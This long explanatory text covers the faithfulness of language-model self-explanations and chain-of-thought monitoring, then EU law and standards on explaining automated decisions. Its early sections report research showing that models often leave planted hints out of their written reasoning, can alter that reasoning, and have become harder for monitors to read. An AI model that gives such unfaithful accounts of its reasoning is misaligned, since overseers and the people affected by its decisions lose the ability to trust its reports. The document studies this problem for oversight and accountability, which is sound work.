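Any language model can write an account of its own answer, whatever its architecture, and readers can follow it without a probe or a dictionary of features. The account can be a chain of thought or a self-explanation given on request after the answer. In both cases, the model generates it word by word, like the rest of its output. This process does not translate the model's activations into text, as a natural language autoencoder tries to do. A fluent account can seem plausible without being faithful, so researchers have devised separate tests of faithfulness.

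### The hint test

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for a model's answer, but they can plant a reason and check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C, then repeats the question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The reasoning behind the second answer passes if it cites the professor's remark as a reason for choosing A, and fails if it argues for A only from the facts of the question, however sensible it sounds.

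The score covers only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 40 of 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the score is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. The biases in the study reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

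Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. Developers later trained models to reason at length before every answer, which might have made the text a better record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

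A low score is good evidence that the reasoning can omit something that decided the answer. A high score shows less, because the test covers only the reason that the tester planted. A model could also score 100 per cent by mentioning every hint, including those it ignored.

### Answers that vary between runs

The hint test assumes that a changed answer has a cause in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this and other assumptions behind the common faithfulness tests fit language models badly, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Suppose a model picks A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and a hint has no effect on it. One run with the hint and one without will still give different answers 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester who ran each version once would attribute each of these changes to the hint and mark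 the model down for not mentioning it.

Testers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but users rarely run models that way. The prompt can also affect the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation, or just adding "Please answer this question", can lower a model's accuracy. The tester may therefore be examining an explanation of a decision the model would not have made without the request.

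These objections apply to tests that rely on single runs, and repeating the runs answers part of them. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran every question four times in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. In most of their tasks, the hint is the correct answer, which the prompt presents as the user's guess. Suppose a model is right in 40 per cent of runs without the guess and 80 per cent with it. At least half of its successes with the guess must be due to the guess. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning from the successful runs and flags the texts that rely on the guess. If it flags 30 per cent of them, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The score is capped at 1, so a monitor that flagged every text would get the maximum. The score also doesn't measure whether the monitor flagged the right runs.

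Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers, without any record of how it reached them. They suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh. A doctor, for example, might ask a model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide alone. Faithfulness matters less in this case because the doctor can check the evidence directly. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a test for faithfulness is still needed wherever the model makes the decision.

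### Training models to name what influenced them

If models omit their real reasons, developers can try rewarding them for including those reasons. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and chooses "to be helpful" as the motive. When the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model switches to "to take credit". Because the added word changed the answer, an explanation that mentions the secrecy earns a reward. If the answer had stayed the same, the model would have been rewarded only for leaving the secrecy out of its explanation.

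The overall score is the correlation between whether the inserted word changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. Suppose the word changes the answer in 50 cases out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 50², or 0.6. Unlike in the basic hint test, a model gets no credit for mentioning every inserted word.

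Cheah and colleagues first trained the models on examples labelled with whether a word had changed the answer. The models learned to predict this well, with correlations up to about 0.66, but still tended to omit the influential words from their explanations. Reinforcement learning with the reward then raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions that the training had not covered.

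The first result seems to be evidence against the view that models have no access to their own reasons. However, a model could achieve the same result by learning which words tend to change answers in general, as an outside observer might. The improvement was also narrow. Training on random words carried over weakly to phrases stating the user's opinion in Llama and did not carry over in Qwen, and training on opinions did not carry over to random words in either model. A bank that trained its model to disclose one kind of influence could therefore not assume that the model would disclose another.

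In an earlier study, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method, leave-one-out scoring, to find the word in each text that mattered most to the model, then trained the model to name it. An explanation passed their test if blanking out the word it named changed the model's answer. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 12 to 30 per cent on the sentiment of tweets but fell from 25 to 20 per cent on news topics.

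Although 30 per cent is low, it is close to the most this test allows. When Doi and colleagues blanked out the most influential word in a sample of tweets, the answer changed only 34 per cent of the time. No single word decided the answer for most tweets, so even an accurate one-word explanation would have failed the test.

### Whether one model's reasoning works for another

Researchers can also test a written explanation on a different model. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), Pal, Bau and Singh replaced one model's reasoning with reasoning written by another. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A separate language model first deleted any direct statement of the answer from the reasoning so that the other models could not copy it.

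On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25 to as much as 66 per cent. On a second set of tasks, which required the models to infer the rule behind some examples, agreement rose from 54 to 62 per cent. Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 per cent of the calculations right with no reasoning text, but only 24 per cent when given the smallest model's reasoning.

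Training can also increase agreement without increasing accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a small DeepSeek model on the medical task. Agreement among the models that received its reasoning rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent.

These results show that reasoning text can steer an answer, which is more than plausibility requires, but not that the text is faithful to the model that wrote it. Suppose a model picks A because of a professor's remark and then writes a clever argument for A from the facts. Other models that read the argument may all pick A, even though the argument played no part in the first model's choice. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare tended to give higher ratings to the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement, but they rated only four kinds and did not have to use the reasoning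 for anything.

The same experiments suggest that the written reasoning was often unnecessary. On average, the five models got 29 per cent of the calculations right with the reasoning left blank and 32 per cent with their own reasoning. Similar accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, but the models evidently did much of the calculation without writing it down.

### When the computation bypasses the text

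How much a model has to write down depends partly on its architecture. In an ordinary transformer, information moves upwards through the layers. A later token can use what the network computed for earlier tokens at the same level, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If each layer could carry out one step of a calculation, a 60-layer model would need four passes for 200 steps that each depend on the one before. It would have to write something between passes, which a reader could see but might not understand.

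If the calculation needs only 50 steps, the model can finish it in one pass and doesn't need to write out any reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore most informative on problems too long for a single pass. A more capable model can do more of a problem in each pass, so its written reasoning can become less informative even if the architecture stays the same.

Recurrent depth, or looping, extends the pass itself. If a model has F layers that run once and R layers that run T times, its effective depth is

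F + T × R

Huginn, the looped model mentioned earlier, has four layers that run once and four that repeat. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 4 + 32 × 4 = 132, although it stores only eight layers. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between written tokens.

Other designs pass information forward without putting it in the text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes an August 2026 study of a model that passes its final activations for one token directly into the computation of the next. In a version with 1 billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so the architecture alone did not determine how much the model wrote.

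### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answers a question about what the model did. Some are hint tests. In others, the monitor has to say which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether its output has a certain property.

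The score is the product of two rates. If a monitor detects 80 per cent of the cases in which a hint mattered and clears 90 per cent of those in which it did not, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that raises the alarm every time scores zero, so this score avoids the weakness in Wang and colleagues' measure.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter texts that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it more often wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. That fits the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier evaluation paper, that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor, and Sol may have found reasoning in its own style easier to interpret.

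Longer reasoning did not always disclose what influenced an answer. In a health test that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Testers have to examine both the reasoning and the answers, because the answers sometimes disclosed an influence that the reasoning omitted.

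OpenAI also prevented the models from writing any reasoning. Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models, including some where it had to answer immediately with a number, leaving no room to reason in the answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When a model can complete a task without written reasoning, a chain of thought may be an accurate summary, but the model does not need it to reach the answer.

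Models can also alter their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. OpenAI is fairly confident that changes in architecture did not cause this increase. It does not make the same claim in the system card about the shorter, less informative reasoning.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*, describes the alarm that followed. Several experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the possibility that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues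 replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible.

Kahn treats looping as established, but Raschka points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it. Pachocki did say that Astra's computational depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limits how much Astra can compute between written tokens, whether or not it loops, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would have the same depth. Pachocki agreed that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable, but attributed the trend to causes other than architecture.

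Raschka thinks greater capability is the more likely cause of the shorter reasoning, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct in writing. On this view, shorter reasoning need not be a worse explanation. Sol already used far fewer tokens than Luna, a smaller model in the same family, for similar results, and few people called it less interpretable for that reason. OpenAI's tests weaken this argument, because Astra's shorter texts often omitted the relevant evidence.

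Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping more directly by running two small looped models from the Ouro family at four, six and eight loops and comparing their reasoning on the same questions. The clearest declines came on three of eight tasks, and only when the prompt discouraged the model from mentioning the hint. The largest was on logic questions, where the smaller model's score fell from 77.9 per cent at four loops to 41.8 per cent at eight. The other five tasks showed no such consistent decline. Comparing looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth gave no evidence that the looped models' reasoning was systematically less informative.

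The Ouro models normally use four loops, so the tests at six and eight were outside their usual setting. The models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and they were trained differently from the ordinary models they were compared with. The study therefore shows that extra depth can make reasoning less informative on some tasks, but not how much looping contributed to Astra's decline, if Astra loops at all.

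OpenAI has since published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of the causes. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline to architectural choices, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as greater capability. This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's earlier statement, unless he meant changes other than these "architectural choices".

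Cost may matter most to a company choosing a model. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, so a company answering millions of requests would pay extra on each one for the more informative reasoning.

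## The right to an explanation and the AI Act in EU law

A company that picks a cheaper model with less informative reasoning may still owe an explanation to the people it makes decisions about. In the EU, one such duty comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define that phrase, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in February 2025 in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

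### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) concerned a customer, identified as CK, who was refused a contract by an Austrian mobile operator because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK went to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her. It had said that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. Dun & Bradstreet gave no further information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough to comply.

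CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the explanation was false. The information she had received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. The statement about equal weighting was short and easy to follow, so it could seem plausible, but on this evidence it was not faithful.

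The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For instance, if everyone aged 30 to 39 received the same value for age, she could see from the range that being 38 instead of 31 made no difference. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the disclosed formula did not reproduce those scores, the company must have used a different one. But the list would contain other people's data.

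The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if it lets the person determine that the decision was really based on that information. In effect, it asked whether the GDPR requires an explanation whose faithfulness the recipient can check.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows them to give their view on an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must give a concise and intelligible explanation even if its system is complicated. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment*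 (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

The company cannot satisfy this duty by handing over the algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It has to explain more than Dun & Bradstreet did, but it does not necessarily have to disclose the formula that the Vienna expert had put on the minimum list.

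The CJEU suggested that, for credit profiles, a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual. The bank in the earlier SHAP example scored applicants as 10 × income + 2 × income × history − 8 × missed payments, with income in tens of thousands of euros and history in years, and required 70 points. An applicant with an income of €40,000, a history of 5 years and two missed payments scored 64. At least three different counterfactuals would be true for this applicant.

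| Change to the applicant's data | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of €43,000 instead of €40,000 | 43 + 43 − 16 = 70 |
| Credit history of 5.75 years instead of 5 | 40 + 46 − 16 = 70 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 40 + 40 − 8 = 72 |

Unlike SHAP values, these statements need no baseline, and anyone who can run the model can check them. But the judgment does not specify how many counterfactuals a company must give or how it should choose them. A bank could give only the least embarrassing one. If the score also depended on the applicant's postcode, all three statements could still be true without revealing that dependence.

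The CJEU answered the question of whether CK must be able to check the explanation together with the questions about its content, and only the phrase "actually applied" in its answer bears on faithfulness. It also confirmed that people can check whether their personal data are correct, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal. CK had noticed a problem because the two results plainly contradicted each other. A false explanation that agreed with the refusal would break the same rule, but an applicant would have little chance of detecting it.

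### Trade secrets and scoring agencies

If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out provisions like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), American courts, by contrast, accepted the lack of an explanation from COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, because the algorithm was proprietary and the decision had a separate rationale.

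This procedure puts the authority or court in a better position than the applicant to test faithfulness. With the formula and the data, it could recalculate the score or change an input and see how the score changes. The GDPR also lets authorities demand all the information they need for their work. However, the judgment requires the authority or court only to balance the competing interests, and does not mention running the model.

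Dun & Bradstreet had scored CK, but the phone operator had refused the contract, so it was not obvious that the scoring company had made a decision. The CJEU suspended CK's case until it had settled that point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. As Górski summarises the ruling, Article 22 applies to a score from an outside agency if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Without that ruling, the agency could have argued that it made no decision, and the lender could have argued that it did not know the logic behind the score.

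### Who owes what to whom

Two later laws add duties for lenders (the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023) and for high-risk systems (the AI Act). The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duties under the Act: documentation, instructions and explanations to the people affected.

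| Provision | Who owes what | To whom | At what point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data owes meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | The person the decision concerns | On request |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender owes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing and its effect on the decision | The consumer | On request, if the assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
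| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider owes technical documentation of the design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability | Authorities and bodies that assess conformity | Before the system goes on the market or into use |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider owes instructions covering capabilities, limits and how to interpret outputs | The deployer | With the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider owes measures that make human oversight possible | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | Before and during use |
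| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | After the decision |

The three rights for individuals apply under different conditions. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while the directive requires only that automated processing be involved. If a loan officer reads a score alongside payslips and a reference, gives the score modest weight and then decides, the GDPR right probably does not apply, but the directive's does. Górski regards the lower threshold as an improvement, though he finds the directive's terms "logic", "significance" and "effects" as vague as the GDPR's.

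Article 86 of the AI Act provides a narrow right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the people affected consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes one category of Annex III systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead of Article 86 to credit scoring. The CJEU has now found a right to an explanation in the GDPR as well, so Article 86 seems likely to matter most where a person makes the final decision outside consumer credit. An example is a manager who uses a high-risk system to help choose whom to hire.

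### The postponed dates

The GDPR right already applies. Member states had to apply the new consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply later because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The original dates below come from the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026).

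| High-risk systems | Original date for Articles 11, 13 and 14 | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

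Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in another chapter. In practice, people may still be unable to use the right until later, because the sections that define high-risk systems are among those postponed. Also, under the amended transitional rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems later undergo significant design changes. On a plain reading, this exception covers any Annex III system in use today.

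The exception has no general end date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not change its design could avoid the Act's high-risk duties indefinitely. Replacing the model later with one of a different architecture would probably count as a significant change and require a technical file. Evidence about the old model might be of little use by then.

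### Clear explanations without a measure of faithfulness

The terms "meaningful", "clear" and "comprehensible" describe what an explanation should do for its reader. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" adds that the explanation should accurately describe the system. None of these provisions specifies how to measure that accuracy, how much an explanation may change between similar cases, or what score would be good enough.

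In the earlier credit example, SHAP produced two main reasons for one refusal, depending on the baseline. A bank could state either one clearly in a letter. If the bank changed the baseline between requests, applicants with almost identical files could receive different reasons. The technical file has a similar weakness, because defensible choices in circuit analysis can lead to contradictory statements about the same model. The Act's articles leave the choice of method and test open, though European harmonised standards could supply the missing measures.

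### Turning the AI Act's duties into scores

Sovrano and colleagues tried to make that choice easier. A legal expert on the team read the AI Act's provisions and non-binding recitals, along with case law and scholarship. The team then translated the duties into properties that an explanation method should have.

| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
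| Includes only features that influenced the output | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Omits no feature that influenced it | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Stays stable under small changes | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is short | Required | Not required | Not required |
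| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |

The first three properties belong to faithfulness and the next two to robustness. Sovrano and colleagues call these two groups a "non-negotiable baseline". This is their interpretation of the Act's purposes, and a regulator or court could read the same articles differently. Sovrano and colleagues also argue that Article 86 calls for an explanation of one decision after it is made, while Annex IV calls for an account of the whole system beforehand. Under their rules, LIME is unsuitable for Annex IV however well it scores, because it explains single predictions.

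They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. All ten are model-agnostic, meaning they do not depend on a particular architecture. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings and revised every one after reviewing the literature. For each article, they divided the ratings by 5 and took a weighted average within faithfulness, robustness and complexity, with weights of 1 for required properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partly required ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for the groups the article covers.

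For Article 86, the Anchors method averages 0.68 across robustness, faithfulness and brevity. Its published ratings are 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which give a robustness score of (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. It scores 0.70 for faithfulness and the full 1.00 for brevity. Among other methods, RuleSHAP builds rules guided by SHAP values, CEM looks for features whose presence or absence is enough to support the decision, and DiCE generates counterfactuals.

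| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 and Annex IV (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence in the technical file and condensing the results into simpler rules or trees for the documentation. They caution that a high score does not prove compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods compared.

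Anchors ranks second even though it received the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers' own table lists as mandatory for Article 86. Averaging allows this because the method's brevity rating offsets its stability rating. If a property is mandatory, a method that lacks it should fail whatever its other scores. The ranking is also sensitive to individual judgments. Lowering the brevity rating of Anchors from 5 to 4 would reduce its overall score to 0.61 and move it from second place to fifth. The researchers' sensitivity test could not detect this because it varied the legal weights, by up to 0.2, but not the ratings.

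Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with experimental results. SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for including only features that influence the output, but conditional SHAP can credit rent in a model that uses only income. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP 4 for stability and LIME 1, but LIME ranked above SHAP in Mersha and colleagues' imperfect test on film reviews. A single rating for SHAP has to cover every baseline, sampling scheme and model people use it with, so a bank would learn more by testing its own version on its own system.

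### Justification in place of technical explanation

Górski argues that better technical explanations would still be the wrong thing to give consumers. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they can give for it. People expect a judge to explain a ruling by giving the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not by describing their own brain activity. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

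A justification for refusing a loan would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that the applicant and a supervisor can assess. Similarly, European data protection guidelines call for information about which categories of data an organisation uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile and how the profile affects the decision.

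Górski supports the argument with studies in which lawyers struggled to use technical explanations. In one, an explanation method highlighted the parts of a text most relevant to a classification. The lawyers were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, and did not know what to make of the highlights. Aggregate weights can also mislead an individual applicant. Income might carry half the weight across all cases, yet a poor credit history might decide that applicant's case. Even so, Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted aggregate weights as sufficient.

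He does not discuss the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which answers part of his criticism. The CJEU also rejected formulas as explanations for consumers, and it required an account of how the company reached a specific result, which would be hard to give using aggregate weights alone. But the court still required the explanation to cover the procedure "actually applied", which a justification need not do. Suppose a model deducts points from applicants over 50, and the bank's refusal letter cites two missed payments. Since the payments were missed and the bank's policy allows refusal on that ground, the justification may be sound even though the deduction for age pushed the score below the threshold.

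Górski grants that technical explanations can help in such a case, because they can show that a model discriminates by age and give the applicant an argument for court. He also suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit false statements. This calls for caution, because the hint tests described earlier show that language models can write sensible arguments for answers they reached for other reasons.

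A technical explanation can also be useful when nobody suspects discrimination. An applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have secured the loan knows which entry in the record to check first. A counterfactual does not prove that a decision was wrong, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed. But if the bank recorded an on-time payment as missed, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to have the record corrected, and the corrected score would be 72.

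## Technical and sector standards for explanations

EU law requires companies to explain certain decisions but does not specify how to test the explanations. Legislators often leave such details to standards, in which expert committees set out agreed requirements or advice. Standards bodies and regulators have published documents on explainability for AI in general, for cars and for banks. Most of these documents give advice or let each company choose the level of explainability, so a company could follow them and still give unfaithful explanations.

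### Specifications, certifiable standards and harmonised standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing or their members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. The specification can contain requirements, guidance or both.

A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an auditor can refuse to certify a company that has not done the required risk assessment. Certification is not evidence that a particular explanation is faithful.

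A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. A harmonised standard with a test of faithfulness would therefore give companies a strong reason to run that test.

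In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards. For transparency, it wanted design measures and instructions that help users understand a system's output. Their joint committee covered transparency, logging and human oversight in a draft, prEN 18229-1. The work fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delays were one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Following a draft standard does not give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act.

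### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254 (*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models …*), a technical specification published in September 2025. It describes explanation methods and offers guidance on choosing among them. Its introduction presents these methods as approaches organisations can use to comply with regulations. Because its scope is limited to description and guidance, a company cannot fail an audit against it, whereas it could fail one against ISO/IEC 42001.

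The specification first sets out what different people need from explanations. A developer may want to find faults, a user may want to know how far to rely on a system, and a provider may have to show that it complies with the law. The needs of auditors, regulators and the people affected by decisions are listed separately. The specification then covers the life of a system from inception to retirement. For development, evaluation and deployment, it separates the component that produces explanations from the use of explanations to improve the system. Later stages include monitoring and re-evaluation.

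It sorts the methods into four main groups:

- empirical analysis, such as studying errors or removing part of a system
- post hoc methods, which developers apply to a finished model
- components that people can understand directly
- methods that depend on the architecture or task, such as having a model generate a rationale as an extra output.

An annex covers risks on the human side, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation and explanations that are too persuasive.

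The definitions matter most for faithfulness. In its March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in a way that people can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would be enough to reach that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Under this definition, the earlier refusal letter that cited two missed payments could count as an explanation, even though a deduction for age decided the case. A company that claims to follow TS 6254 should therefore say whether it is providing a rationale or a justification.

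The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is easier to check than faithfulness, but an explanation can score well while giving the wrong cause. For example, a bank might say that it refuses everyone with two or more missed payments when its model actually decides by postcode. If both rules give the same result for 97 of 100 applicants, the bank's false explanation will still score well.

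### NIST's four principles and the IEEE's levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats faithfulness as a separate principle. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published as NIST IR 8312, proposes the principles below. The examples of failures are invented.

| Principle | Meaning | How a credit system could fail |
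|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | It refuses a loan and gives no reason |
| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | It sends the applicant a page of formulas |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works | It cites missed payments when the postcode was decisive |
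| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output | It was built for employees but scores a self-employed applicant |

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since a system can make the right decision and give the wrong reason for it. Phillips and colleagues set no test or minimum score for explanation accuracy, and note that researchers have established measures for decision accuracy but are still developing them for explanations.

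The principle of knowledge limits covers a problem that most explanation methods do not address. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. If a picture shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species, the classifier should report that too. A heat map or SHAP values would not give these warnings, because both provide scores for any input the model accepts.

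IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, level 1 requires little more than accessible documentation. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get an immediate answer, and at level 4 the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can check whether a system has these functions, so a system can fail the standard.

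IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision, which rules out a deliberately false answer. But its levels describe the functions a system must offer, without setting a score for how faithful its answers must be. A robot that gives a fluent but mistaken reason could appear to satisfy level 3 unless the assessor also checked that reason. IEEE 2894-2024 deals more directly with explanation methods, but it is a guide, so it suggests approaches without requiring any.

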